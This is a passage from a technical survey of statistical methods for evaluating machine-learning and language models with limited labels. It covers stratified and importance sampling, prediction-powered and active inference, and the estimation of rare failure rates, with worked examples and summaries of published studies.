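This condition differs from the published one, which contains a mistake. The published proof takes the average weighted outcome in a stratum under importance sampling to be p_g, but it is W_g p_g / r_g. In the pool of 10,000, with correct beliefs and the three confidence groups as strata, the published condition wrongly favours the combination, since plain importance sampling is more precise. With the belief of one error in 10,000, the combination is more precise (1.87 against 3.60).

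Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared the methods in ten settings on six datasets. The combination had a higher relative efficiency than plain importance sampling in seven of the settings. The table shows the settings not covered earlier.

| Dataset | Labels | Proportional allocation | Importance sampling | Combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
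| MNIST | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Private dataset | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private dataset | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Plain importance sampling did better than the combination on the private dataset with 2,500 labels, on CIFAR-10 with 750 and on Digits with 80. The first two differences are well within simulation error. On Digits, the paper's appendix gives importance sampling's efficiency as 1.65 instead of 3.44, so that advantage is uncertain too. Most of the combination's advantages are also small compared with the simulation error, and only the one on the breast cancer dataset is clearly larger.

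Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also raised the scores to powers that varied between datasets, from 0.25 to 1. An evaluator without labels would have to guess the power, and could get worse results than these figures suggest. Proportional quotas also don't correct for bad scores inside a stratum. If the evaluator in the example formed strata from something unrelated to confidence, such as input length, each stratum would contain its own confident inputs with huge weights.

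### Warning signs

Evaluators often check an importance sample by calculating its *effective sample size* from the weights:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. (Li, Zrnic and Candès, and also Ma and Candès, use "effective sample size" for a different quantity, the number of random labels that would give equal precision.) A simpler check is to look at the largest weight. In the example with the wrong belief, a typical sample of 200 has an effective sample size of about 16, and its largest weight is 17 times the average. With correct beliefs, the effective sample size is about 136.

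These figures would be the same, and look just as alarming, if the belief were true. The model would then err on one confident input in 10,000, and the design's standard error would be 1.01 points, less than half that of simple random sampling. The weights depend only on the scores, so they can't be used to check whether the scores are right.

The checks can also miss the problem. If the evaluator believes that the model errs on one confident input in a million, 43% of samples contain no confident inputs. In those samples, the weights are all similar and the effective sample size is about 187 out of 200, even though 70% of the pool is left out. The omission does show up in the average weight, which is 0.3 when it should be close to 1.

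Errors are better evidence, when they appear. One error among eight confident inputs would be very surprising if the true error rate were 1 in 10,000, so the evaluator should suspect that either the believed rate or the label is wrong. A correct answer that an annotator wrongly marks as an error also adds 8.7 points. Finding no errors proves little. If the true error rate is 2%, the evaluator needs 149 random labels from the confident group for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

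Checking the design before collecting any labels is therefore safer. Because the evaluator knows every input's chance of selection, they can find the largest weight in the whole pool, including inputs that the draw may miss. That weight divided by n is the most that a single error can add to the estimate, which is 8.7 points in the example and at most 2.5 with a 20% uniform share. The evaluator can also recalculate the standard error with a more pessimistic error rate for the confident group. If a rate of 2% is plausible and would raise the standard error from 1.01 points to 3.60, they should use a larger uniform share or proportional quotas.

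## Using predictions to correct the estimate

Stratification and importance sampling use side information to choose which inputs to label. An evaluator can also use this information after labeling, by checking whether the sample was harder or easier than the pool.

Suppose a simple random sample of 200 from the pool of 10,000 contains 134 confident inputs, 40 middle ones and 26 unsure ones, and the target model is wrong on 3, 8 and 15 of them. The sample's error rate is 13%, but the sample has six more unsure inputs than it would if it matched the pool's proportions. If the evaluator predicts error rates of 2%, 20% and 60% for the three groups, the predictions average 13.1% over the sample and 11.4% over the pool. The sample was therefore about 1.7 points too hard, and subtracting that from its error rate gives an estimate of 11.3%.

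This is the *difference estimator*. If e_i is the predicted probability that the target model is wrong on input i, the formula is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ e_i + (1/n) Σ (z_i − e_i),

where the first sum runs over the whole pool and the second over the labelled sample. The evaluator starts from the average prediction and adds the average prediction error.

The proof that it is unbiased takes one line. Write ē for the average prediction over the pool. In a simple random sample, the average of z_i − e_i is correct on average for the pool, where it equals p − ē, so

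E[p̂] = ē + (p − ē) = p.

The predictions can be as bad as they like, provided the evaluator fixes them before drawing the sample.

Since ē is known exactly, all the uncertainty comes from the prediction errors, and the variance of the estimate is Var(z − e)/n. In the example, every input in a group has the same prediction, so z − e varies only as much as the outcomes vary inside the groups. Var(z − e) is 0.0697, and the standard error is 1.87 points, the same as for strata with proportional allocation.

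### How strongly to correct

Predictions can be informative and still have the wrong scale. A tuning coefficient λ controls how much of the correction to apply:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ z_i + λ (ē − (1/n) Σ e_i).

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary sample error rate, and with λ = 1 it is the difference estimator. It is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the term in brackets averages zero. Its variance is

(1/n) [ Var(z) − 2λ Cov(z, e) + λ² Var(e) ],

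which is lowest at

λ* = Cov(z, e) / Var(e).

This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts z from e. Putting it back into the formula gives

Var(p̂) = (1 − ρ²) p(1 − p) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.56, as in the example, ρ² is 31% and the relative efficiency is 1.45.

For calibrated predictions, λ* is 1. Any λ between 0 and 2λ* gives a more precise estimate than no correction, and any λ outside that range gives a less precise one. An automatic judge that returns only a verdict can have a λ* well below 1. For the GPT-5.5 judge that accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, λ* would be about 0.27 in the example pool. Treating that judge's verdicts as predictions of 0 or 1 and using λ = 1 would give a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 2.25 from ignoring the judge and 2.11 from using λ*.

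Overconfident predictions need the opposite adjustment. If the predicted error rates for the three groups are 1%, 2% and 3%, λ = 1 gives a standard error of 2.22 points, almost no gain. The best coefficient, 26, lowers it to 1.89. Some implementations restrict the coefficient to between 0 and 1, which protects against extreme values but would lose nearly all of the improvement here.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate λ* from the labelled sample. That introduces a small bias and some extra noise, both of which shrink as the sample grows.

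### From survey sampling to active inference

Survey statisticians call the version with an estimated coefficient a *regression estimator*, and textbooks such as William Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* have long covered it. In Monte Carlo simulation, the same method is called a *control variate*. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang used it to evaluate language systems in 2018, combining automatic scores for every output with human ratings of a few.

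In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues generalized the correction into a framework called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which also covers quantities such as regression coefficients. A follow-up, PPI++, added the tuning coefficient. Both treat the inputs as random draws from a larger population, so the average prediction also has some sampling error. This divides the best coefficient by 1 + n/N, a reduction of about 2% with 200 labelled inputs and 10,000 unlabelled ones.

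These methods took the labelled sample as given. In 2024 Zrnic and Candès proposed *active statistical inference*, which spends more labels where the predictions are uncertain. The evaluator goes through the inputs in order and labels input i with probability π_i. If ξ_i is 1 for a labelled input and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ [ e_i + ξ_i (z_i − e_i) / π_i ].

The prediction error on each labelled input represents the errors on similar inputs that the evaluator did not label. The number of labels equals the budget on average, but the actual number can be higher or lower.

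### Which inputs to label when correcting

Correction changes which inputs are worth labelling. With independent draws and selection chances q_i, the part of the variance that depends on the chances is now Σ E[(z_i − e_i)²] / q_i. If the predicted probabilities are right, the expected squared prediction error is e_i(1 − e_i), so the argument that led to the square-root rule gives

q_i ∝ √( e_i (1 − e_i) ).

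Wu and colleagues prove that this choice gives the lowest possible variance when the probabilities are known. The new scores differ most from √e for inputs the model almost certainly gets wrong. An input with a 99% chance of error scores 0.995 under √e and 0.10 under the new rule, because the prediction already accounts for nearly all of the error.

In the example, the average number of draws from each group under the new rule equals that group's Neyman quota, and the standard error is 1.61 points. The table gives the standard error of each design with and without correction, assuming accurate predictions.

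| How the evaluator selects 200 inputs | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sampling | 2.25 | 1.87 |
| Strata, proportional allocation | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Chances proportional to √e | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| Chances proportional to √(e(1 − e)) | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Correction adds nothing to either stratified design. It compensates for a sample with too many or too few low-confidence inputs, and a stratified estimate already gives each group its proper weight. An evaluator therefore can't add the gain from correction to the gain from stratification if both use the same signal.

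Bad predictions do less harm when used to correct the estimate than when used to choose the sample. Suppose again that the evaluator believes the model errs on one confident input in 10,000 instead of one in 50. With a simple random sample and λ = 1, the corrected estimate still has a standard error of 1.87 points. If the evaluator also uses those beliefs to set the chances of selection, the standard error rises to 3.22 points, because each confident error in the sample still gets a very large weight.

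### Correction inside strata

Real scores vary within a stratum, so correction may still help after stratification. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, correct the estimate in each stratum with a separate coefficient, because an automatic rater can be reliable on some inputs and poor on others. For example, it may judge answers about the capital of France well and answers about the best way to cook a hamburger badly, so using one coefficient for both would be a compromise. They set each stratum's quota in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of z − λe, which they estimate from the rater's confidence.

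Fisch and colleagues tested this on summaries that people had rated for faithfulness to the source document. With 300 human ratings, the method was about as precise as an ordinary estimate from 600. When they used photographs to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms, the unequal quotas alone narrowed the confidence interval by a further ten percentage points. They compared their method with ordinary sampling and with unstratified correction, but they did not test strata without any correction, so we can't tell how much of the gain the strata would have given without it.

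Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, approach the overlap from the other side and ask what strata add to a corrected estimate. Their setting is a randomised trial in which a language model scores every essay and people score a sample. If d_g is the average prediction error in stratum g and d the average over the pool, strata with proportional allocation reduce the variance by about

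(1/n) Σ W_g (d_g − d)².

This is the earlier formula for the saving from strata, with prediction errors in place of outcomes. With proportional allocation, strata help a corrected estimate only when the average prediction error differs between strata. In the example, the accurate predictions have an average error of zero in every group, so the saving is zero. The overconfident predictions are off by an average of 1, 18 and 57 points in the three groups, and strata lower the standard error of the λ = 1 estimate from 2.22 points to 1.87.

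Mozer and colleagues simulated 810 scenarios with 1,000 repetitions each. Stratifying made no difference to the corrected estimate when the prediction errors had the same average and spread in every stratum. It helped most when the average error differed between strata. When the spread differed, unequal quotas were also worthwhile, mostly if few essays had human scores. However, the simulated quotas used the true spreads, which an evaluator would have to estimate.

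### A direct test on language models

Liu, Zou and colleagues measured what each use of a score adds to stratification. Three of their datasets record which of two responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, judged every pair in both orders. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, has 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions. Each answer comes with a human verdict on whether the cited evidence supports it, and an automatic score for the same thing. Because every item had a human label, Liu, Zou and colleagues could hide the labels, reveal a quarter of them to each method, and compare the estimates with the true averages.

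On the preference data, strata and correction were almost interchangeable.

| Use of the judge's scores | Reduction in mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Ten strata, no correction | 6.6% to 38.3% |
| Linear correction, no strata | 5.5% to 38.4% |
| Linear correction added to ten strata | −0.5% to 0.8% |

The last row is relative to the ten strata alone. To see whether a better correction could have helped more, Liu, Zou and colleagues calculated the best fixed coefficient for each stratum from all the human labels, which an evaluator would never have. This ideal linear correction reduced the error by only 1.00% to 5.27% across all the datasets. Curved corrections did no better. When they estimated a separate coefficient for each stratum from the sample, the error on the preference data rose by about 3% to 9%, because each of the ten strata had too few labels to estimate its coefficient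 well.

Fogliato and colleagues had found a similar overlap on images. Neither result rules out a gain from correcting with a signal other than the one used to form the strata, such as a second judge that makes different mistakes.

Moving labels between strata had larger effects, reducing the error in some cases and increasing it in others. For one AttributedQA system, human verdicts did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring strata. Quotas based on the scores moved labels away from these strata and halved the mean squared error. For another system, the automatic score was close to 1 throughout the top stratum, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. The quotas cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, and the error rose by 72%. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 settings, while making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

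### Whether a pilot pays for itself

Liu, Zou and colleagues then tested whether a pilot sample could find better quotas than the scores. The pilot took about a fifth of the labels, spread in proportion to stratum size, and the spread of the prediction errors in it determined the remaining quotas. They combined the labels in three ways:

- *Completion* uses each pilot label only for the input it belongs to, as Choi and colleagues do. It is unbiased.
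- *Composite* averages the pilot result and the completion estimate with weights fixed in advance. It is also unbiased.
- *Pooling* treats all the labels in a stratum alike, which can bias the estimate when the pilot has influenced the quotas.

The choice mattered more than the quotas. Compared with proportional strata and no pilot, the learned quotas lowered the mean squared error for none of the 19 AttributedQA systems with completion, for one with composite and for 14 with pooling. Completion is expensive even when the quotas don't change. With m pilot labels out of n, it multiplies the variance by

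(1 − m/N) / (1 − m/n),

which is 1.19 when the pilot is a fifth of the budget and the budget is a quarter of the pool.

Learned quotas with pooling had 14 wins, but a simpler design did better. When the evaluator ignored the pilot's results and set the remaining quotas from the automatic scores, the error fell for 17 systems, and it was lower than with learned quotas for all 19. These quotas don't depend on any labels, so pooling doesn't bias the estimate and the evaluator needs no pilot round. In effect, the design allocates a fifth of the labels in proportion to stratum size and the rest according to the scores. That mixture is probably why it was safer than quotas based on the scores alone. For the system whose error had risen by 72%, the rise was now 25%.

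Averaging the learned quotas with the score-based ones worked even better on AttributedQA. The averaged quotas beat the score-based design for 17 of the 19 systems and typically reduced the error by about 7%. On the preference data, they did better in only one of eight settings. A pilot can therefore help, but an evaluator with a new dataset has little basis for predicting when it will.

### Active inference against plain strata

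Liu, Zou and colleagues ran the same comparison for methods that choose individual inputs. One was RobustASI, their name for the robust sampling method of Li, Zrnic and Candès. With about 250 labels, RobustASI was more precise than its uniform-sampling version for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. But it was more precise than ten strata with proportional allocation and no correction for only four systems. A version of the original active inference with a cap on the number of labels was more precise than the same stratified estimate for seven. On the preference data, RobustASI was less precise than the stratified estimate in all eight settings.

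RobustASI also exceeded the budget in about 48% of runs, though adjusting for this did not change the count of four. In 12 of its 15 losses, its mean squared error was within 11% of that of the strata. It also uses its 32 pilot labels only for the inputs they belong to, which raises its mean squared error by about 11% according to the formula for completion. This could account for many of the losses, and a version that made better use of the pilot labels might be competitive. An evaluator choosing a method today still has good reason to start with strata.

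Unequal selection inside the strata did not consistently help either. With proportional quotas and LURE weights, it changed the mean squared error on AttributedQA by between −5% and +1%. When predictions were added to that estimate, the change ranged from −5% to +16%.

### Correction in active testing

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add the correction to active testing. Their method, Prediction-Powered Active Testing, uses one model to choose inputs and a second, stronger model to predict the labels of the whole pool. If L_m is the target model's loss on the input at draw m, and M_m is the loss it would have if the predicted label were correct, the estimate is

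(1/n) Σ v_m [ L_m − λ (M_m − M̄) ],

where v_m is the LURE weight and M̄ is the average of M over the pool. The selection chances follow the root mean square of the whole quantity in square brackets. An input with a large but predictable loss is therefore no longer a priority.

They suggest fixing λ at 1 for a strong predictor or ½ for a weaker one. When M varies about as much as L, λ = 1 reduces the variance if the correlation between the two weighted totals is above ½, and λ = ½ reduces it if the correlation is above ¼. The evaluator can also re-estimate λ as labels arrive, but this makes the estimate slightly biased, and in some experiments the error rose briefly early on.

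The tests covered four regression datasets and two sets of photographs, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The corrected method had a lower median squared error than both simple random sampling and uncorrected active testing in nearly every case. On the photographs, uncorrected active testing did worse than simple random sampling, probably because the model that chose the inputs predicted the losses poorly. The corrected version was less sensitive to poor predictions because the weights multiplied smaller numbers. Removing either the correction or the new selection rule increased the error.

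These medians can hide occasional large errors, as in the earlier active-testing studies, and the losses were continuous, not right-or-wrong outcomes. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also did not compare the method with stratified sampling. An evaluator would most want to see that comparison, because RobustASI's advantage shrank in the same comparison.

### Predictions from earlier models' results

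The largest gains come from a richer signal. *Factorized Active Querying*, the benchmark method of Wu and colleagues, learns from the answers of thousands of earlier models. It gives each model i a list of numbers u_i, which can be thought of as its abilities, and each question j a matching list v_j of the abilities it requires. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

σ(u_i · v_j),

where σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A new model starts with the average abilities of the old ones, and every answer it gives updates them.

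At each draw, the evaluator computes

ē + (z − e) / (N q)

from the current predictions and chances, and the final estimate is the average over all the draws. Each of these values is unbiased because the predictions and chances depend only on earlier answers. Early on, the method favours questions that reveal most about the new model's abilities. It then shifts towards the √(e(1 − e)) rule, and it always keeps a small uniform share.

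Wu and colleagues used results for 4,400 models, treating the older half as history and testing the method on the newer half. With a complete history, the method was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. For example, 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro gave about the same precision as 7,500 sampled uniformly. This may overstate the method's advantage, because the paper's formula for uniform sampling includes each question independently and scales up the number of correct answers. That estimate has a higher variance than one from a simple random sample of fixed size, by a factor of 1 / (1 − accuracy), or 1.67 for a model that is right 40% of the time.

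The strongest alternatives, which predicted each question's difficulty from its average past result, needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions as the new method. The new method was still clearly better with only 12% of the past results. With 0.1%, it was slightly better, except at the two largest budgets, where it had no advantage. For a benchmark with no past results, Wu and colleagues used predictions from similar questions on another benchmark, and the gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32 times.

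Much of the benefit seems to come from the predictions rather than from how the method selects questions. Wu and colleagues gave the same predictions to ordinary active inference, which was less precise than the new method at small budgets but equalled or beat it at some larger ones.

### Estimates from predictions alone

If the predictions are very good, the evaluator could skip the correction and report their average. Active surrogate estimators, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2022, do this. The evaluator uses the labels to train a surrogate model and then averages the loss it predicts over the pool:

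p̂ = (1/N) Σ e_i.

The evaluator can now pick whichever inputs would most improve the surrogate, without having to draw them at random or weight them. One label can improve the surrogate's predictions for thousands of similar inputs.

With very few labels this can be the best available estimate. In the example, ten random labels give a corrected estimate with a standard error of 8.3 points. Predictions whose average is wrong by three points would be far more accurate. If the average prediction is off by b, the corrected estimate catches up at about

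n = 0.0697 / b²

labels, which is 28 for an error of five points, 77 for three and 174 for two. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues saw this pattern in some of their regression tests, where the surrogate's predictions alone had the lowest error at very small budgets and then lost to the corrected estimate.

Benchmark compression relies on a similar argument. Language models' results on different questions are highly correlated, so results on a few well-chosen questions can help predict the rest. Some methods, such as tinyBenchmarks, group questions by how earlier models answered them, test the new model on representatives of each group and predict the remaining results. Others skip whole benchmarks and predict their scores from scores on other benchmarks. Ling and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 20% of the questions in widely used benchmarks gave results close to the full score. A developer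 who checks a new version of a model every day may reasonably accept a small, unknown bias to save that much testing.

The bias comes from assuming that the new model resembles the old ones. A model from another family, or a much stronger one, may fail on different questions, and a subset chosen from past results can miss those failures. Ling and colleagues note that after a large jump in ability, the advantage may shrink and random sampling can remain competitive. Running the same subset again doesn't reduce the bias. In the example, the overconfident model's predicted error rate averages 1.4%, while the true rate is 11.4%. Labeling about ten randomly chosen test cases would give an equally accurate estimate.

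An evaluator could label a random sample to check for such a bias, but the average prediction error in that sample is the term that the difference estimator adds. Measuring the bias to within one point therefore takes as many labels as estimating the accuracy to within one point, about 700 in the example.

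## Measuring very low failure rates

In a million queries, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails about 1,000 times and a model with 99.999% accuracy fails about 10 times. We can hardly distinguish them with an ordinary test of 200 random queries, because the first model makes no errors in 82% of such samples and the second makes none in 99.8%.

### How many random tests a rare failure needs

When the failure rate p is small, the standard error of a simple random sample is about √(p/n). With p at 1 in 100,000 and 200 labels, that is 0.022 percentage points. This would be excellent precision for an accuracy estimate, but it is 22 times the failure rate itself. For rare failures, the useful measure is the standard error as a fraction of the rate:

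√(p/n) / p = 1 / √(np).

Since np is the expected number of failures in the sample, the evaluator needs about 100 failures to estimate any small rate to within a tenth of its value. That precision requires ten million tests when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, but about 780 in the pool of 10,000, where the error rate is 11.4%.

A sample with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, p. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If 200 tests produce no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

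### When a few inputs hold most of the failures

Suppose the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator has identified the riskiest 0.1% of inputs. The table shows how many tests the square-root rule requires for a standard error of a tenth of that rate, depending on what share of the failures this group contains.

| Failures in the riskiest 0.1% | Tests needed | Relative efficiency |
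| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (no useful information) | 10 million | 1 |
| 50% | 5.3 million | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.2 million | 8.3 |
| 99% | 170,000 | 58 |
| 100% | 9,900 | 1,010 |

These gains are far larger than the 1.75 from the same rule in the pool of 10,000. They require giving the risky group more than its proportional share of the tests. With 90% of the failures in that group, proportional allocation would reduce the variance by less than 1%.

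The same concentration can make the estimate very unreliable if the evaluator is wrong about where failures occur. Suppose the evaluator believes that the group contains every failure, and draws 10,000 tests, 80% from the group and 20% uniformly from all inputs. The sample contains about 80 failures, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 11% of that. But if a second group, unknown to the evaluator, causes just as many failures, the true rate is 2 in 100,000. Only the 2,000 uniform draws can reach the second group, and 98% of samples contain no failures from it, so they look the same as if it did not exist. In the other 2%, a single failure raises the estimate from 1 to about 51 in 100,000. The estimate is still correct on average, but its true standard error is more than 60 times the one calculated from a typical sample.

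*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language-model failures, calls this problem *under-coverage*. It warns that the estimate can collapse even when the new sampling distribution yields more failures than before.

### Rare matches between databases

An early application in machine learning was *entity resolution*, deciding which records in two databases refer to the same person or product. If both databases list the same 3,000 people once each, they form nine million pairs, of which only 3,000 match. Random sampling works well for estimating accuracy, but even a program that never reports a match would be 99.97% accurate. Recall is more informative but much harder to estimate. If recall is 90%, estimating it with a standard error of five percentage points requires about 36 true matches, and finding them by random sampling would take about 108,000 labels.

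*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) divides the pairs into strata by similarity score and keeps a running estimate of the share of matches in each. After every label, it updates the chances of selection using the F-measure formula that Sawade and colleagues derived. That formula can give some pairs no chance of selection, so the method mixes in some uniform sampling to ensure that every pair can be selected. The method needed up to 83% fewer labels, with the largest saving on a dataset with about one match per 3,000 pairs.

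Their later paper, *Needle in a Haystack*, extended the approach to other measures and tested it on seven pools. On a pool with 1,075 non-matches for every match, random sampling and proportional strata had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that sampled likely matches more heavily. After 2,000 labels, the new adaptive method was the best or tied for best on six of the seven pools. Fixed importance sampling did about as well when the classifier's scores were accurate, and random sampling was competitive when the classes were more balanced.

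### The cross-entropy method

An evaluator may have no score that points to the rare failures. The *cross-entropy method*, which engineers use to simulate rare breakdowns, learns a sampling distribution from the failures themselves. Suppose a program generates test questions by filling in several variables, such as names and numbers:

1. Start with the original distribution, for example with every value of each variable equally likely.
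2. Draw N questions, run the model on them and keep only the failures.
3. Give each failure the weight w, which is the question's original chance divided by its current chance.
4. For each variable, calculate what share of the failures' total weight belongs to each value, and move the chances of those values towards these shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds.
6. Draw M questions from the final distribution and estimate the failure rate as (1/M) Σ w z.

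The weights in step 3 keep the method from overstating the share of failures caused by values it already draws more often. Suppose value A causes four times as many failures as value B, and the evaluator now draws A at five times its original rate. A round might find 40 failures with A and 2 with B. Each failure with A has a weight of 1/5, so the weighted totals are 8 and 2, and the shares are 80% and 20%. Without weights, B's share would fall to 5% and keep shrinking in later rounds.

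The method is named after cross-entropy, which cross-entropy-based sampling also uses to match a sample to the pool. Here the update minimises the cross-entropy between the evaluator's ideal distribution and the one they can actually draw from. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) explains that this also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the program chooses each variable independently, the weighted shares in step 4 give the minimum.

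The method can't start without failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even a first round of 100,000 tests has a 37% chance of finding none, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Engineers can often start from near misses instead, because a simulator measures how close a system came to breaking, but answers marked only right or wrong have no near misses. The method also draws the variables independently, so if a model fails only on 3 × 8 and 4 × 7, the learned distribution will also favour 3 × 7 and 4 × 8.

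### Rare errors in school arithmetic

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. It turns nine questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates with roughly 100,000 versions each. A formula computes the correct answer to every version. This matters because, if a model fails on 1 in 100,000 questions, an answer key with one mistake per 1,000 would produce 100 false failures for every real one.

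They tested Qwen2.5-Math 7B, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a question several times, and the majority answer counted. The failures were highly concentrated:

- In a question about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio included 1 cup of water. The model tended to convert the cup into teaspoons, which the question did not call for.
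- In a question about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7, which appears in one version in 31. It worked out 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
- In a question about a fruit harvest, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of 35 units. It often got 35 × 43 wrong.

The cross-entropy method ran for ten rounds of 500 to 100,000 questions, and each round moved the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards the failures. The final distribution included a uniform share of 10%, 30% or 50%. The table shows some of the results with a 10% share. The last column is the ratio of uniform tests to guided tests needed for confidence intervals of the same width.

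| Model and number of votes | Question | Failure rate | Reduction in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, 16 | Fruit harvest | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen, 16 | Fruit harvest | 0.31% | 17 times |
| Qwen, 16 | Fish lengths | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss, 24 | Juggling balls | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| gpt-oss, 24 | Fish lengths | 0.017% | 3.6 times |
| Gemini, 16 | Popcorn | 2.6% | None |

The figure of 156 is exceptional. The median reduction was 4.6 times across the 17 combinations of model and template that had failures at the highest number of votes. Judging by the paper's figures, practically every failure in the exceptional case involved 35 × 43, which appears in one version in 540, and Gemini got about half of those versions wrong. With eight votes instead of 16, the reduction was only 2.75 times, and with four there was almost none. More votes remove accidental errors but leave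 systematic ones. Most users, however, ask a question once, and Kim, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for single answers.

To account for learning the distribution, the comparison counts either the questions used in the learning rounds or those needed for the final estimate, whichever is larger, on the grounds that the evaluator can reuse the learning questions in the final estimate. The published algorithm, however, draws a new final sample. If the reported intervals come from that version, the two numbers should be added, and the method could need up to twice as many questions as reported. The reported reductions also assume the best number of questions per round, which an evaluator would have to guess. Each test counts once however many votes it takes, so with 16 votes the model has to produce 16 times as many answers as the stated number of tests.

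The more precise estimates separated models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as equal. On the fish question with 16 votes, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate (0.0614%) was 2.4 times that of gpt-oss (0.0254%), with Gemini in between (0.0328%). The order changes between templates. Gemini failed less often than gpt-oss on a question about dice (0.34% against 2.6%) but more often on the one about popcorn (2.6% against 0.37%).

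The lowest nonzero failure rate measured was 17 times the "five nines" rate of 1 failure in 100,000. For combinations with no failures, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.00053%, based on a million tests and 99% confidence. But Kim, Gu and colleagues simulated those tests by repeatedly drawing from a set of 16 to 40 stored answers per question, so the limit is probably too low for new answers.

### Fixed and random outcomes

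Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the ideal distribution as selecting each question in proportion to its probability of failure. This is correct if every question either always fails or never does, but a majority vote on the same question can be wrong one time and right the next. Chen and Choe (2017) prove in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* that the square-root rule gives the lowest variance when outcomes are random.

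With random outcomes, selecting exactly in proportion to failure probability would save nothing, but the cautious updates partly make up for this. After ten rounds, each moving a tenth of the way, about 35% of the original distribution remains, and the final uniform share adds more. In the earlier example, 0.1% of the inputs have 90% of the failures. If a single variable identifies those inputs and the updates are accurate, the reduction is 4.7-fold, compared with 8.3-fold under the square-root rule. Cao and Choe adapted the cross-entropy method to aim for the square-root form directly, and tested it on a wind-turbine simulator.

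### Robots, vehicles and harmful answers

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, measured how often a simulated four-legged robot failed on bumpy ground. The rate was 3.58 in 10,000, so random testing would find about one failure every 2,800 runs. They trained a model to predict which of 10,000 possible bumps were dangerous, and used its predictions to make those bumps more likely in tests. In about 120,000 runs, random testing would have found around 43 failures, while the guided tests found at least 681. The gain in precision is smaller than the increase in failures suggests, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights and can vary enormously.

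Another test used a real robot arm that put a banana on a plate. In 50 weighted trials, the improved controller had an estimated failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only 12.4. The risk model that chose the test scenes had also guided the controller's training and decided when the specially trained part took over. A danger that the risk model failed to detect could therefore be missing from the training and rarely tested.

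In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that had to brake behind another and crashed in 0.845% of cases. Their upper limit on the crash rate approached the true value faster with importance sampling than with random tests. For a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million flights gave an upper limit of 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with random tests. They drew only 15% of the flights specifically from the region where they had learned to expect failures, and that region left some failures out. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided methods found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none.

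Rare failures can also occur among a language model's possible answers to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, chosen with the cross-entropy method, and reweights them by how likely the original model was to produce each one. This required 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and spends more of the budget on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

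### Undiscovered kinds of failure

A low estimate with a small standard error is good evidence about the kinds of failure that the sampling distribution favours, but much weaker evidence about other kinds, because only the uniform draws reliably test for them. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 draws were uniform. If no unfamiliar failure appears among them, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that undiscovered kinds have a combined rate below 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 150 times the estimated failure rate.

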